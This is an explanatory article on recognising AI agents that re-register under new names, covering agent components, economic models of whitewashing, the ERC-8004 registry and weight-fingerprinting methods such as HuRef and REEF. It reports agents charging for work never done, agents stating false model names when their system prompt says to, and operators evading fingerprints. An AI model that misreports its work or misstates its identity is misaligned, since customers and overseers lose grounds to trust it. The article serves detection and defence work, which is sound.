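# Recognising AI agents under new names by their behaviour and their weights

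## What persists when an AI agent changes its name

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (a program that produces text) plans and carries out tasks with software tools. It can search websites, send messages, run code or pay bills. An agent deals with strangers under a name, and customers, websites and other agents can record its behaviour under that name, much as buyers rate a seller. The record is useful only while the same agent keeps using the name.

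Suppose an agent called Marlow rebooks flights through an online marketplace. It charges customers for changes it never makes, complaints pile up, and the marketplace delists it. A week later, an agent called Tern registers there with no record and offers the same service. Dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing, and it tempts any operator who finds getting a new name less of a burden than keeping the old record. The marketplace wants to know whether Tern is Marlow, but the answer depends on what counts as the same agent, because an agent has several parts and its operator can replace most of them separately.

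### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model together with its system prompt, harness, memory and operator, acting under a name. If it charges fees, it also has a payment account. The costs below are rough estimates for a small operator who uses off-the-shelf software.

| Part | What it is | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or company that runs the agent | A front: a new company, or a friend's details |
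| Base model | The trained language model, which many unrelated agents may share | Often one setting, though the new model may do the job worse |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model, usually hidden from customers | Minutes of rewriting |
| Harness | The software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results | Hours or days of reinstalling and reconnecting |
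| Memory | Stored notes, customer histories, unfinished tasks | Nothing to delete it, but the operator loses what was in it |
| Payment account | Where the fees go | Anything from an email address to a bank's identity check |

Some operators can replace an agent's model by selecting another from a menu. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found nine that let users choose among models from different providers. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) moved a working agent to another host, replaced its model and harness together (from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude) and switched it to another chat service. The agent kept its identity record, memory, program code and task history throughout. Zhao and Zhao's purpose was honest, since they want a personal agent to keep working after its suppliers change,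 but an operator with the same control could change an agent's name and keep everything else. They claim only mechanical continuity, and they did not establish that the agent behaved the same way after the move.

Some agents run on a model that contains nothing specific to them. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes one such agent, Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Everything that makes it Ada is in a written specification and stored memories. The surrounding software inserts these into each session, so someone who inspected the model itself would find only Claude Sonnet.

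The payment account differs from the rest because a third party may control it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that banks already have to establish who their customers are, while some other services tie an account only to a pseudonymous internet user. If Marlow's fees went to a bank account, the operator would have to get past the bank's identity checks to replace it, but if they went to a pseudonymous account, the operator could just open another.

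### Four claims that sound alike

"Tern is Marlow" can mean any of these:

- Same operator: one person or company runs both.
- Same configuration: both combine the same model, system prompt, harness and sampling settings (the settings that control how much chance enters the choice of words).
- Same model version: both run one particular release, with identical weights.
- Same model family: both run some model from one line, whether an older or newer release or a modified copy.

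In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) draw similar distinctions for incident records, which could attach to a single session, a user, the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024, or all versions of GPT-4. They compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one Boeing 747 and its maintenance history. Knowing that Tern and Marlow run the same model doesn't establish that they are the same agent, just as knowing that an aircraft is a 747 doesn't establish which 747 it is.

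The same configuration implies the same model version, and the same version implies the same family. The reverse does not hold, and none of the three implies the same operator. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so unrelated agents very often share a family. If 900 agents on the marketplace rebook flights and are spread evenly over three families, learning that Tern shares Marlow's family rules out 600 of them, but Tern is still one of 300 agents in that family.

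A configuration match is much better evidence, but its strength depends on how unusual the configuration is. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products in the index, has businesses fill in fields in ready-made prompt templates and runs only on OpenAI models, so two honest firms could easily end up with agents that differ by a few lines. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) treats a shared base model and system prompt as a "high-fidelity proxy" for a shared criminal organisation behind two scam conversations. That seems fair for a gang's private script, but much less fair for a template that anyone can buy. The proxy would also fail if Marlow's operator rewrote the system prompt, because the configuration would change while the operator stayed the same.

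The claim that matters to the marketplace depends on why Marlow cheated. If the operator told it to overcharge, only the operator matters. If the model tends to report work it has not done, the version matters, and the marketplace should check every other agent on that version, whoever runs it.

### Weights, and the ways to alter them

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict missing or next words across a huge body of books, articles and websites. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, so a fine-tuned copy is a new version in the same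 family.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights and need not share the teacher's design, but it can pick up the teacher's habits along with its skills. Developers can also merge several models by combining their weights, or quantise a model by storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation, merging and quantisation among the changes that a method of recognising models has to withstand.

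Changing an agent's system prompt or harness does not change its weights, although a harness has its own effects on what the agent does. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that some harnesses blank out parts of passwords before the model reads them, and that harnesses differ in how long they let a slow command run.

### What an observer can get at

Someone with the weights can compare them directly with those of a known model. This is unlikely to be possible for Marlow and Tern, since most of the indexed agents run on closed models whose developers do not release the weights. An observer may instead be able to question the agent freely, as any customer can in a chat window, or set it a task, as the marketplace does when it places a test order and records how Tern handles it. An airline whose website Tern visits is in the weakest position. It did not give Tern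 its instructions and never sees Tern's replies to customers, so it has only page requests and their timing to go on.

Security researchers have terms for these positions. Liu and colleagues call access white-box when the verifier has the weights, grey-box when only limited internal information is available, and black-box when the verifier can only send queries. Pasquini and colleagues classify observers by their control over the model's inputs and their view of its outputs. An active observer submits questions and reads the answers, a passive one reads answers to questions someone else chose, and a blind one sees only the effects of the agent's actions.

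The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Pasquini and colleagues work with honeypots, decoy computer services that attract attackers, and classify their approach as both passive and blind. But they build the service that the attacking agent encounters, and can make that service require a written change record before it releases a password. An observer who controls an agent's surroundings can therefore learn some of what an observer who sets its task would learn.

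### Identification, linking and their errors

Identification means picking the model behind an agent from a list of known models, such as working out which of six models Tern runs on. Linking means deciding, without a list of candidates, whether two encounters were with the same agent, such as whether the agent in a March conversation also wrote an April one. The marketplace's problem with Tern is a linking problem. Identification can help, mostly by ruling out matches, but even then, finding a different model shows only that the configuration has changed.

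In a closed-set test, the true answer is always among the candidates, as when a researcher tests six models and offers the same six as answers. In an open-set test, the true answer may be missing, as it would be if Tern ran on a model released last week, so the method must be able to answer "none of these". A method that always picks the nearest candidate can do well in a closed-set test and still give last week's model the name of an older one with high confidence.

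A false acceptance means matching something to a known identity that isn't its own, such as mistaking an honest newcomer for Marlow. A false rejection is the opposite error, such as treating the real Marlow as a stranger. Most methods produce a score and leave someone to choose the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Even with a false acceptance rate of only 1%, the marketplace would wrongly accuse 50 out of 5,000 honest newcomers.

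AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate true pairs from false ones before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false pair:

AUC = P(score of a random true pair > score of a random false pair)

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. White and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 when their method compares one conversation with one other. So if someone draws a pair of conversations with the same agent and a pair with different agents, the matching pair gets the higher score about 77 times in 100. That figure does not reveal how many honest agents a marketplace would accuse at the threshold it chose.

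Papers on this subject use terms inconsistently. Pasquini and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for working out which model, down to its version, runs a system. White and colleagues call that "attribution" and use "fingerprinting" for linking. Liu and colleagues reserve "fingerprinting" for patterns that a model has anyway, and call a deliberately planted signal a watermark. They found the same kind of planted signal called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. The meaning of "open-set" also varies. Pasquini and colleagues apply it to a text classifier because they can add new models without retraining it, but the classifier still assigns every case to the nearest model it knows. From here on, "fingerprint" means any measurable pattern in weights, answers or actions that distinguishes one model or agent from others, and the two tasks are still called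 identification and linking.

### Why not ask the agent?

A language model has no built-in knowledge of what it is. Li and colleagues explain that unless fine-tuning teaches a model its own name, it answers from its pre-training text, which contains many other models' names. In their 2024 tests, seven of 27 models misidentified themselves. Later models have the same problem. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

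Indirect questions are even less reliable for identifying a model. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid the question of identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures and put it to 16 models, in 90 or 120 conversations each. The share of conversations in which a model stated a wrong identity outright ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, so the habit is not stable even within a model family.

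A wrong name also does not show where a model came from, so a model that calls itself Claude may have no connection with Claude. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, but they did not test known pairs of teacher and student. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of the models that misidentified themselves, found them clearly distinct, and attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods.

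When models identify themselves correctly, they tend to name only their family. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, which model they were. They gave the correct family in 314 of 320 trials but never their actual model name. Such answers support a claim about an agent's family, which isn't enough to pick Tern out of its group of 300.

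Agents carrying out tasks are less consistent in naming their model than models in a chat. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that required a connecting agent to state its model, and let agents running on 15 different models attack them. In 32% of runs the agent gave at least one false name, and only 49% of all the declarations named the true model. Many of the rest were placeholders or the names of retired models. Agents often seemed to fill in the field just to get past it. One agent running on Grok-4.6 connected 123 times under 69 different spellings. The researchers still identified the right model in 89% of runs by discarding names on a prepared list of common fakes and taking the first one left.

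But those agents had no instructions to hide anything, and Marlow's operator has good reason to give some. In a further experiment on six models, Pasquini and colleagues used the system prompt to tell agents to state a particular false model name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying them by their declarations fell from 95% to 8%.

An agent's statement of its own name is no more reliable than its statement of its model's name. The software package, chat account, host machine and model may all have names, and Zhao and Zhao warn that a new session may report any of these instead of the agent's own. Copying an agent's files to a second server also copies its identifier, so two agents can give the same name, each having read it correctly from its files.

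Labels in an agent's web requests have a similar weakness, because any attacker can mimic a name in a request, as Chan and colleagues observed in 2024. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index publish the stable browser labels and network addresses that a website would need to check them, and six present themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The signature lets a website verify that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but a great many people use it, and Marlow's operator could be any of them.

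## Theory: when a cheap new name defeats reputation

Marlow's operator has a reason to come back as Tern only if a fresh start is worth more than carrying on honestly under the old name. Economists began studying this choice in the late 1990s, when free email accounts and auction sites such as eBay had made it easy to get a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how much cooperation survives when anyone can freely drop a bad name, and later papers build on that analysis.

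### A game among strangers

Friedman and Resnick imagine a large group of players who meet in random pairs in each period. Both players in a pair decide at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a player gets one unit more by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

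At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average (ten if α = 0.1). Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can see who is behind it, so a cheat who takes a new name looks like a newcomer.

If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating: cooperate with everybody except a player who broke the rule last period. A player who cheats gains 1 this period and loses 2 in the next, when the new partner cheats in return. With α = 0.1, the cheat has a 90% chance of still being there next period, so the expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain.

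This rule fails when names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone is supposed to treat newcomers well. The group could instead punish collectively, with everyone cheating for ever after a single offence by anyone. In theory this works even with free names, since a cheat can't escape the punishment by changing names. But people hit the wrong key or lose their connection, and a few enjoy wrecking things, and a single such act would end cooperation for good. Shortening the punishment doesn't help in a large group. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 passes without a mistake, so the group would be punishing itself almost permanently.

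### Paying dues

The group can do better by making a new name worth less than an old one. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", veterans with clean records cooperate with each other, as do newcomers. When a newcomer meets such a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran is allowed to cheat. Anyone who breaks these rules does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

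Veterans don't have to cheat newcomers every time. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given period. A rule-breaker who returns under a new name loses 2q on meeting a veteran, who may now cheat. On meeting another newcomer the loss is only q, because a veteran would have had the chance to cheat that newcomer. Ignoring mistakes, newcomers make up a share α of the group, so the expected loss is

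(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)q

The first factor is the chance of still being in the game. Cheating gains 1, so the whole expression has to reach 1. With α = 0.1, this requires q to be about 0.58.

An honest newcomer then loses about 1.05 units in the first period, compared with being treated well, which is everything the period would have brought. Those who stay recover roughly half of that by cheating later newcomers. Over an average stay of ten periods, the net loss is about 0.53 units out of 10, or 5%. If a fifth of the players left each period instead of a tenth, the loss would be 11%. Players who leave early are hurt most, because they leave before they can recover any of their loss.

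In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers are usually less crude. Friedman and Resnick point out that an eBay seller might post goods to an established buyer at once but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first. Friedman and Resnick also retell a newspaper story about a girl who posed as a parent for months in an online support group of some 400 parents of premature babies. The group started checking that its members were parents, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

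Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does substantially better than letting veterans cheat newcomers, even honest ones, when the group is large, mistakes are rare but never absent, and turnover is below 30%. Veterans must on average expect to gain enough more than newcomers to make a good name worth keeping, or someone will cheat and restart under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to cheat newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. Starting newcomers on small, low-risk deals wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomer forgoes.

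The result depends on the conditions of the game, and other researchers have questioned how widely it applies. Gupta and Singh (2013), in *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, cite work by Feldman and colleagues that supports punishing newcomers only when turnover is high. They propose that file-sharing networks estimate whitewashing from unexplained arrivals and lower every newcomer's starting reputation accordingly. This spares newcomers when there is little whitewashing, but the penalty may otherwise have to be harsh. In their example, where names are free and the average reputation is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a newcomer can start with at most 0.036 if cooperating is to be a better strategy than whitewashing.

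### Entry fees and one name per person

With an entry fee, newcomers pay their dues in money. Anyone who cheats and returns has to pay again, and newcomers who have paid can be treated well from the start. But people value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example with α = 0.1, a unit of money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee has to be about 111 units to cancel a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player expects to gain at most 10 from the whole game, so the poor stay out. Paying the fees back to the players would reduce this problem, but it would also tempt people to stay just to collect, and anyone planning a short stay would still lose.

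They prefer an identifier that a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person within a given "arena", such as one auction site or a set of support groups. People can still use other names, but everyone cheats those who do, so choosing the once-only name commits a person to not starting again under a new one. Cooperation returns to nearly the level it reaches with permanent names, without requiring dues from newcomers.

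The intermediary can certify a name without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptographic technique, called a blind signature, using an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before, and signs the envelope unopened. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant then has a certified name that the intermediary cannot trace to them.

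This works only if the intermediary knows who is applying and nobody is willing to apply on someone else's behalf, because an operator who can borrow a friend's details gets a second name. If the arena covers only flight rebooking, Marlow's operator can move on to hotel bookings with a clean record, but an arena covering the whole internet would link activities that people have good reasons to keep separate.

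### Reputation as something to cash in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players have the same amount at risk in every meeting, however long their record. Real customers send more business to a seller with a better record, which gives that seller more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds its model around this effect.

They describe a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them, so a perfect score from three customers has a high F and a low M. The amount of business, v, rises with both and is zero if either is zero. In their simulations, v is the square root of F × M.

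In every period the decision-maker either works honestly or betrays its customers once and restarts. Gatta and colleagues call the decision-maker the agent, but for Marlow it would be the operator, who collects the money. An honest operator earns a fee f on each unit of business and pays for good work, which improves F later. A dishonest one takes a share θ of all the business in hand, pays a reset cost k, and starts again with little reputation. With d as the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period, the comparison is:

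- Honest work: fv − cost of quality + d × value of the name after honest work
- Betrayal: θv − k + d × value of the restarted name

A better reputation raises both lines, so it can make betrayal more or less tempting. When reputations change slowly and nobody has to put up a deposit, temptation grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − d), the value of collecting the fee on one unit of business for ever. Gatta and colleagues mostly use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. If d is 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 that a thief takes at once, so a growing reputation makes betrayal more tempting. If d is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 and a growing reputation makes it less tempting.

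With d = 0.9, their reset cost of 0.05, and a new name that starts with F and M at 0.01, their formula has operators switch to betrayal once v passes about 0.45 in the limiting case where reputations don't change at all. For an operator with F and M both at 0.3, honesty is worth 0.18 and betrayal about 0.17. With both at 0.6, honesty is worth 0.36 and betrayal about 0.38, so the operator gains by giving up a good name even though the new one never recovers. A marketplace that is suspicious only of newcomers is therefore exposed to betrayal by operators with good reputations. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the switching point stayed close to the formula's while reputations changed very slowly. As reputations changed faster, it moved further from the formula's, and the temptation to betray no longer always rose with reputation.

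They also compare a cheat who must restart under a new name with one who must keep the old, damaged one. A forced restart generally deters cheating more, because the old name keeps its maturity even after its ratings fall. Whitewashing can still be an escape, because a real operator can choose whichever name is better, while the model imposes one or the other. After the delisting, Marlow's old name was worth almost nothing on the marketplace, so the option of a new one could only make cheating more attractive.

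### What a stake adds and costs

A stake is a deposit that an operator forfeits for misconduct. Gatta and colleagues set it as a share of the business the operator handles. Unlike a bad review, this penalty works even if nobody recognises the operator under a new name, because the money is already gone.

A modest stake can remove the temptation to betray. In the limiting case above, a stake of 10% of the business does so at every level of reputation, if tying up one unit of money costs the operator 0.03 per period in lost returns. For an operator with a perfect record (v = 1), honesty is then worth 0.57 and betrayal about 0.56, compared with 0.60 and about 0.66 without the stake.

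The stake also costs honest operators money, because they can't earn a return on the deposit elsewhere. If the lost return per unit is greater than 1 − d, raising the stake can make betrayal more tempting for an operator with a lot of business, although within the model's assumptions this never makes an honest operator cheat. A larger stake also lowers the quality of honest work, because the operator keeps less of each future unit of business and so has less reason to spend money on winning it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal, and deposits that either earn interest or have few other uses.

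Someone must also decide when an operator forfeits the money. Friedman and Resnick considered bonds of this kind in a footnote and preferred entry fees, which need no central authority to judge behaviour. In Marlow's case, the authority would have to establish whether an airline booking had changed, and the operator would presumably dispute it.

### ERC-8004, a registry with cheap names

Gatta and colleagues apply their model to ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was meant to let agents from different organisations find and judge one another without an existing relationship. It has an identity registry that gives each agent a number and links to a description of its services, a reputation registry that collects feedback from customers, and a validation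 registry that records independent checks of an agent's work.

A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* represents each agent as a token that its owner can transfer, and its registration function requires no proof of who the owner is. The registry can therefore show that two reviews concern the same token, but not that two tokens have the same operator. Gatta and colleagues describe this as protocol identity without economic identity. A good record can also pass to a new owner with the token, so the operator may change while the name stays the same. The draft leaves the rules for stakes and forfeits to outside validation services.

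The registries went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 registrations by 13 May across Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service. Registering in bulk is easy. On Ethereum, 48% of the agents were registered in batches, the largest containing 182. Some of these batches came from platforms that register agents on behalf of their users, so the owner of a wallet with many names isn't necessarily planning to use and discard them.

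Cheap reviews may do more damage than cheap names. The contract stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open other accounts and rate it from those. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of submitting a review at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as accounts acting in coordination. Without the flagged reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid feedback left. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents can lose in payments, cites figures from the same study showing that more than 98% of reviews include neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task.

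In Gatta and colleagues' terms, a whitewasher on such a registry can buy some maturity instead of restarting with almost none. That raises the value of a new name and makes cheating more attractive. When Xiong and colleagues did their study, the validation registry, where checks backed by stakes would belong, had no confirmed deployment on the main networks. Their figures cover fake reviews and empty registrations, but not how many operators had dropped a bad name. Gatta and colleagues haven't fitted their model to the registry's data, so their results show how cheating could be profitable there but can't tell us how common it is.

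### Adding recognition

Friedman and Resnick assume that a returning cheat is indistinguishable from a newcomer, and Gatta and colleagues don't model recognition either. Recognising returning cheats by their behaviour is an old idea, though. Gupta and Singh mention a proposal by Chen and colleagues to identify whitewashers in file-sharing networks by their habits, which should stay the same under a new name. The calculation below illustrates what recognition could add. It comes from none of these papers, and its values are invented.

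| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gain from cheating now, compared with honest conduct | 50 |
| d | Discount factor | 0.9 |
| VH | Value next period of still having the good name | 100 |
| V0 | Value next period of an unrecognised new name | 70 |
| k | Reset cost, due next period | 5 |
| p | Chance that the marketplace recognises the returning agent | varies |
| VX | Value next period once the marketplace has recognised it | varies |

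Cheating pays if

G + d[(1 − p)V0 + pVX − k] > dVH

The right-hand side is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Without recognition, the left-hand side is 50 + 0.9 × (70 − 5) = 108.5, which is larger, so the operator cheats.

Suppose first that an agent, once recognised, can no longer trade in this market, so that VX = 0. The left-hand side becomes 108.5 − 63p, which falls to 90 when p is about 0.29. A detector that caught only three in ten returning cheats would therefore be enough to deter the operator.

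Now suppose a recognised agent can easily change its fingerprint and come back once more, so that VX = 60. The left-hand side becomes 108.5 − 9p. Even if the marketplace recognises every returning agent (p = 1), cheating is worth 99.5 and honesty only 90, so no detector, however accurate, can deter this operator.

The difference between V0 and VX is what recognition costs the operator. If a recognised agent can always return by changing its fingerprint, that difference is the cost of the change, including any business lost in the meantime. Call it c. Rearranging the inequality shows that honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

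p × c ≥ G/d − (VH − V0) − k

With these values the right-hand side is about 20.6.

| Cost of changing the fingerprint, c | Value once recognised, VX | Recognition rate needed, p |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 50 | None is enough |
| 10 | 60 | None is enough |

Because the recognition rate p and the cost c of changing the fingerprint are multiplied together, halving either one does the same harm.

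An operator might not need to change the fingerprint deliberately. If the detector misses at random, independently for each new name, the operator can keep registering until one gets through. That takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, each costing k. If retries are immediate, p has to reach about 0.80, rather than 0.29, to make cheating unprofitable. If the detector instead responds to something stable in the agent, a second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

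With the same numbers, the marketplace could deter the operator without a detector by treating newcomers badly enough to push V0 below about 49, but every honest newcomer would then bear the loss. Recognition is attractive because it penalises only returning cheats, except when the detector accuses the wrong agent.

The inequality assumes that cheating always ruins the old name and that the marketplace acts on every match. It also applies only to an operator who weighs future earnings. If Marlow overcharged because its model tends to report work it hasn't done, and the operator never noticed, the threat of recognition wouldn't change Marlow's behaviour, though recognition could still keep Marlow out of the marketplace.

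The value of c depends on which part of the agent leaves the fingerprint. It is tiny if the fingerprint comes from the system prompt. If it comes from the base model, c is mostly what the operator loses by running a different model or altering the current one. That loss may be close to zero when another model rebooks flights just as well.

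## Experiments with access to the weights

If an agent's fingerprint comes from its base model, the weights are the most direct place to look for it. The marketplace could test whether Marlow's model descends from Tern's, or the reverse, or both from a common parent, without questioning either agent, if it could obtain both sets of weights. Researchers developed such tests mainly to catch developers who fine-tune someone else's model and present it as their own, so the results are evidence of descent between models and only indirect evidence of an agent's identity.

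### Why weights identify a model

Most of a model's weights start as small random numbers. Two training runs that start from different random numbers end with very different weights, even if the finished models behave alike. Training a finished model further changes its weights much less. *HuRef* (Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that once pre-training has settled, the direction of a model's weights barely changes through further pre-training, fine-tuning or training on human feedback.

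"Direction" here treats a list of weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random arrows are close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random arrows averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.9 is almost 58 standard deviations from that average, so it can't be an accident.

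Unrelated models can have similar weights for reasons other than chance. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a model, have weights that usually start at 1. Suppose two unrelated models each have 4,096 of these weights, and training scatters them independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cosine similarity between the two sets will be about 1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96, because both started at 1. Subtracting each set's average first lowers the score to about 0. Anyone who relies on a similarity score therefore needs to know how high unrelated models score on the same measure.

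### Quantities that survive rearrangement

Direct comparison can also miss a real match, because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the other with 4 and 5. Swapping the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the model's answers, because the next layer adds up the same contributions. But the list of incoming weights changes from (2, 4) to (4, 2), and the cosine between the two lists is only 0.8. In a layer with thousands of neurons, shuffling them can bring the cosine close to 0.

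*HuRef* solves this by comparing quantities that such rearrangements don't change. In the two-neuron layer, multiplying each incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, whichever neuron comes first. *HuRef* builds larger products of this kind from a model's attention layers, which relate words to each other, and its feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), the method then turns the products into a picture that people can compare by eye, and uses a zero-knowledge proof to verify it. The proof lets a developer show that a fingerprint is genuine without revealing the weights.

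Later methods handle rearrangement differently. Liu and colleagues describe AWM, a 2025 method that first aligns parts of the two models, such as the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words and pieces of words), then measures their similarity. They warn that weight comparisons are typically weak after distillation or merging unless the method explicitly accounts for those changes.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix of weights stretches its inputs along its main directions and don't change when rows or columns are reordered. It reports clear separation between related and unrelated models, and stable scores after instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests), quantisation, pruning (deleting part of a model to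 make it smaller) and changes related to distillation. With singular values, unrelated models no longer score near 0 automatically, because the values are never negative and tend to fall off in similar curves, so the separation has to be established by experiments on pairs of models whose relationship is known.

### Comparing internal representations

Another approach is to compare what the weights do to a text. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called a representation. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the representations inside Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta. The classifier was about 80% accurate on fine-tuned descendants of that model and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated models. But it needed 4,096 numbers as input, so it couldn't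 be used on a pruned model that produced only 2,048, and reordering the neurons would also disrupt its predictions.

REEF avoids both problems by comparing relationships between texts:

1. Run the same 200 texts through both models and record the representations at one layer.
2. For each model, fill in a 200 × 200 table showing how similar its representations of every pair of texts are.
3. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages.
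4. Measure how well the two tables agree.

The measure in the last step is centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables, up to a constant that cancels in CKA. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two tables. The tables are the same size however wide the models are, and reordering the neurons does not change them.

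Across all layers, models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average similarity to it of 0.96, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.997 and 0.22. OpenLLaMA and Amber, which copy Llama's design but were pre-trained separately, also scored low. The gap between related and unrelated models depended on the texts used. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements.

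### What fine-tuning, pruning and merging did

Zhang and colleagues compared REEF with the cosine similarity of all the weights and with HuRef's invariant products, which they ran themselves. The table shows some of their scores. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Altered model and its source | Plain cosine | HuRef's products | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: Llama-2-7b fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
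| WizardMath: 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2: 13 billion tokens | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Llemma: 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Individual weights pruned (Wanda) | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Whole sections pruned, then more training (Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B) | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Weights averaged with other models' (EvoLLM-JP, compared with Abel) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.937 |
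| Trained to combine several models' predictions (FuseLLM, compared with Llama-2-7b) | 1.000 | 0.104 | 1.000 |

REEF holds up very well when a model is modified. Llemma's score hardly changed after 700 billion tokens of extra training, about a third of the amount used to pre-train Llama-2-7b. REEF also stayed effective when Zhang and colleagues removed up to 90% of a model's parameters, although models pruned that heavily produced poor text. They report that deliberate attempts to train the resemblance away left the model unusable.

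Some of the scores for the competing methods look odd. FuseLLM's weights are almost identical to Llama-2-7b's by plain cosine, so HuRef's products should be too, yet they score 0.104. HuRef was designed to withstand reordering, but it scored 0.19 when Zhang and colleagues only reordered Llama-2-7b, and 0.98 or more when they did the same to two other models. Their run of HuRef may not have matched the original method exactly. WizardMath scored 0.025 by plain cosine but 0.999 by HuRef's products, which looks more like the two lists of weights were misaligned, perhaps because of an extra vocabulary entry, than like the weights had changed that much.

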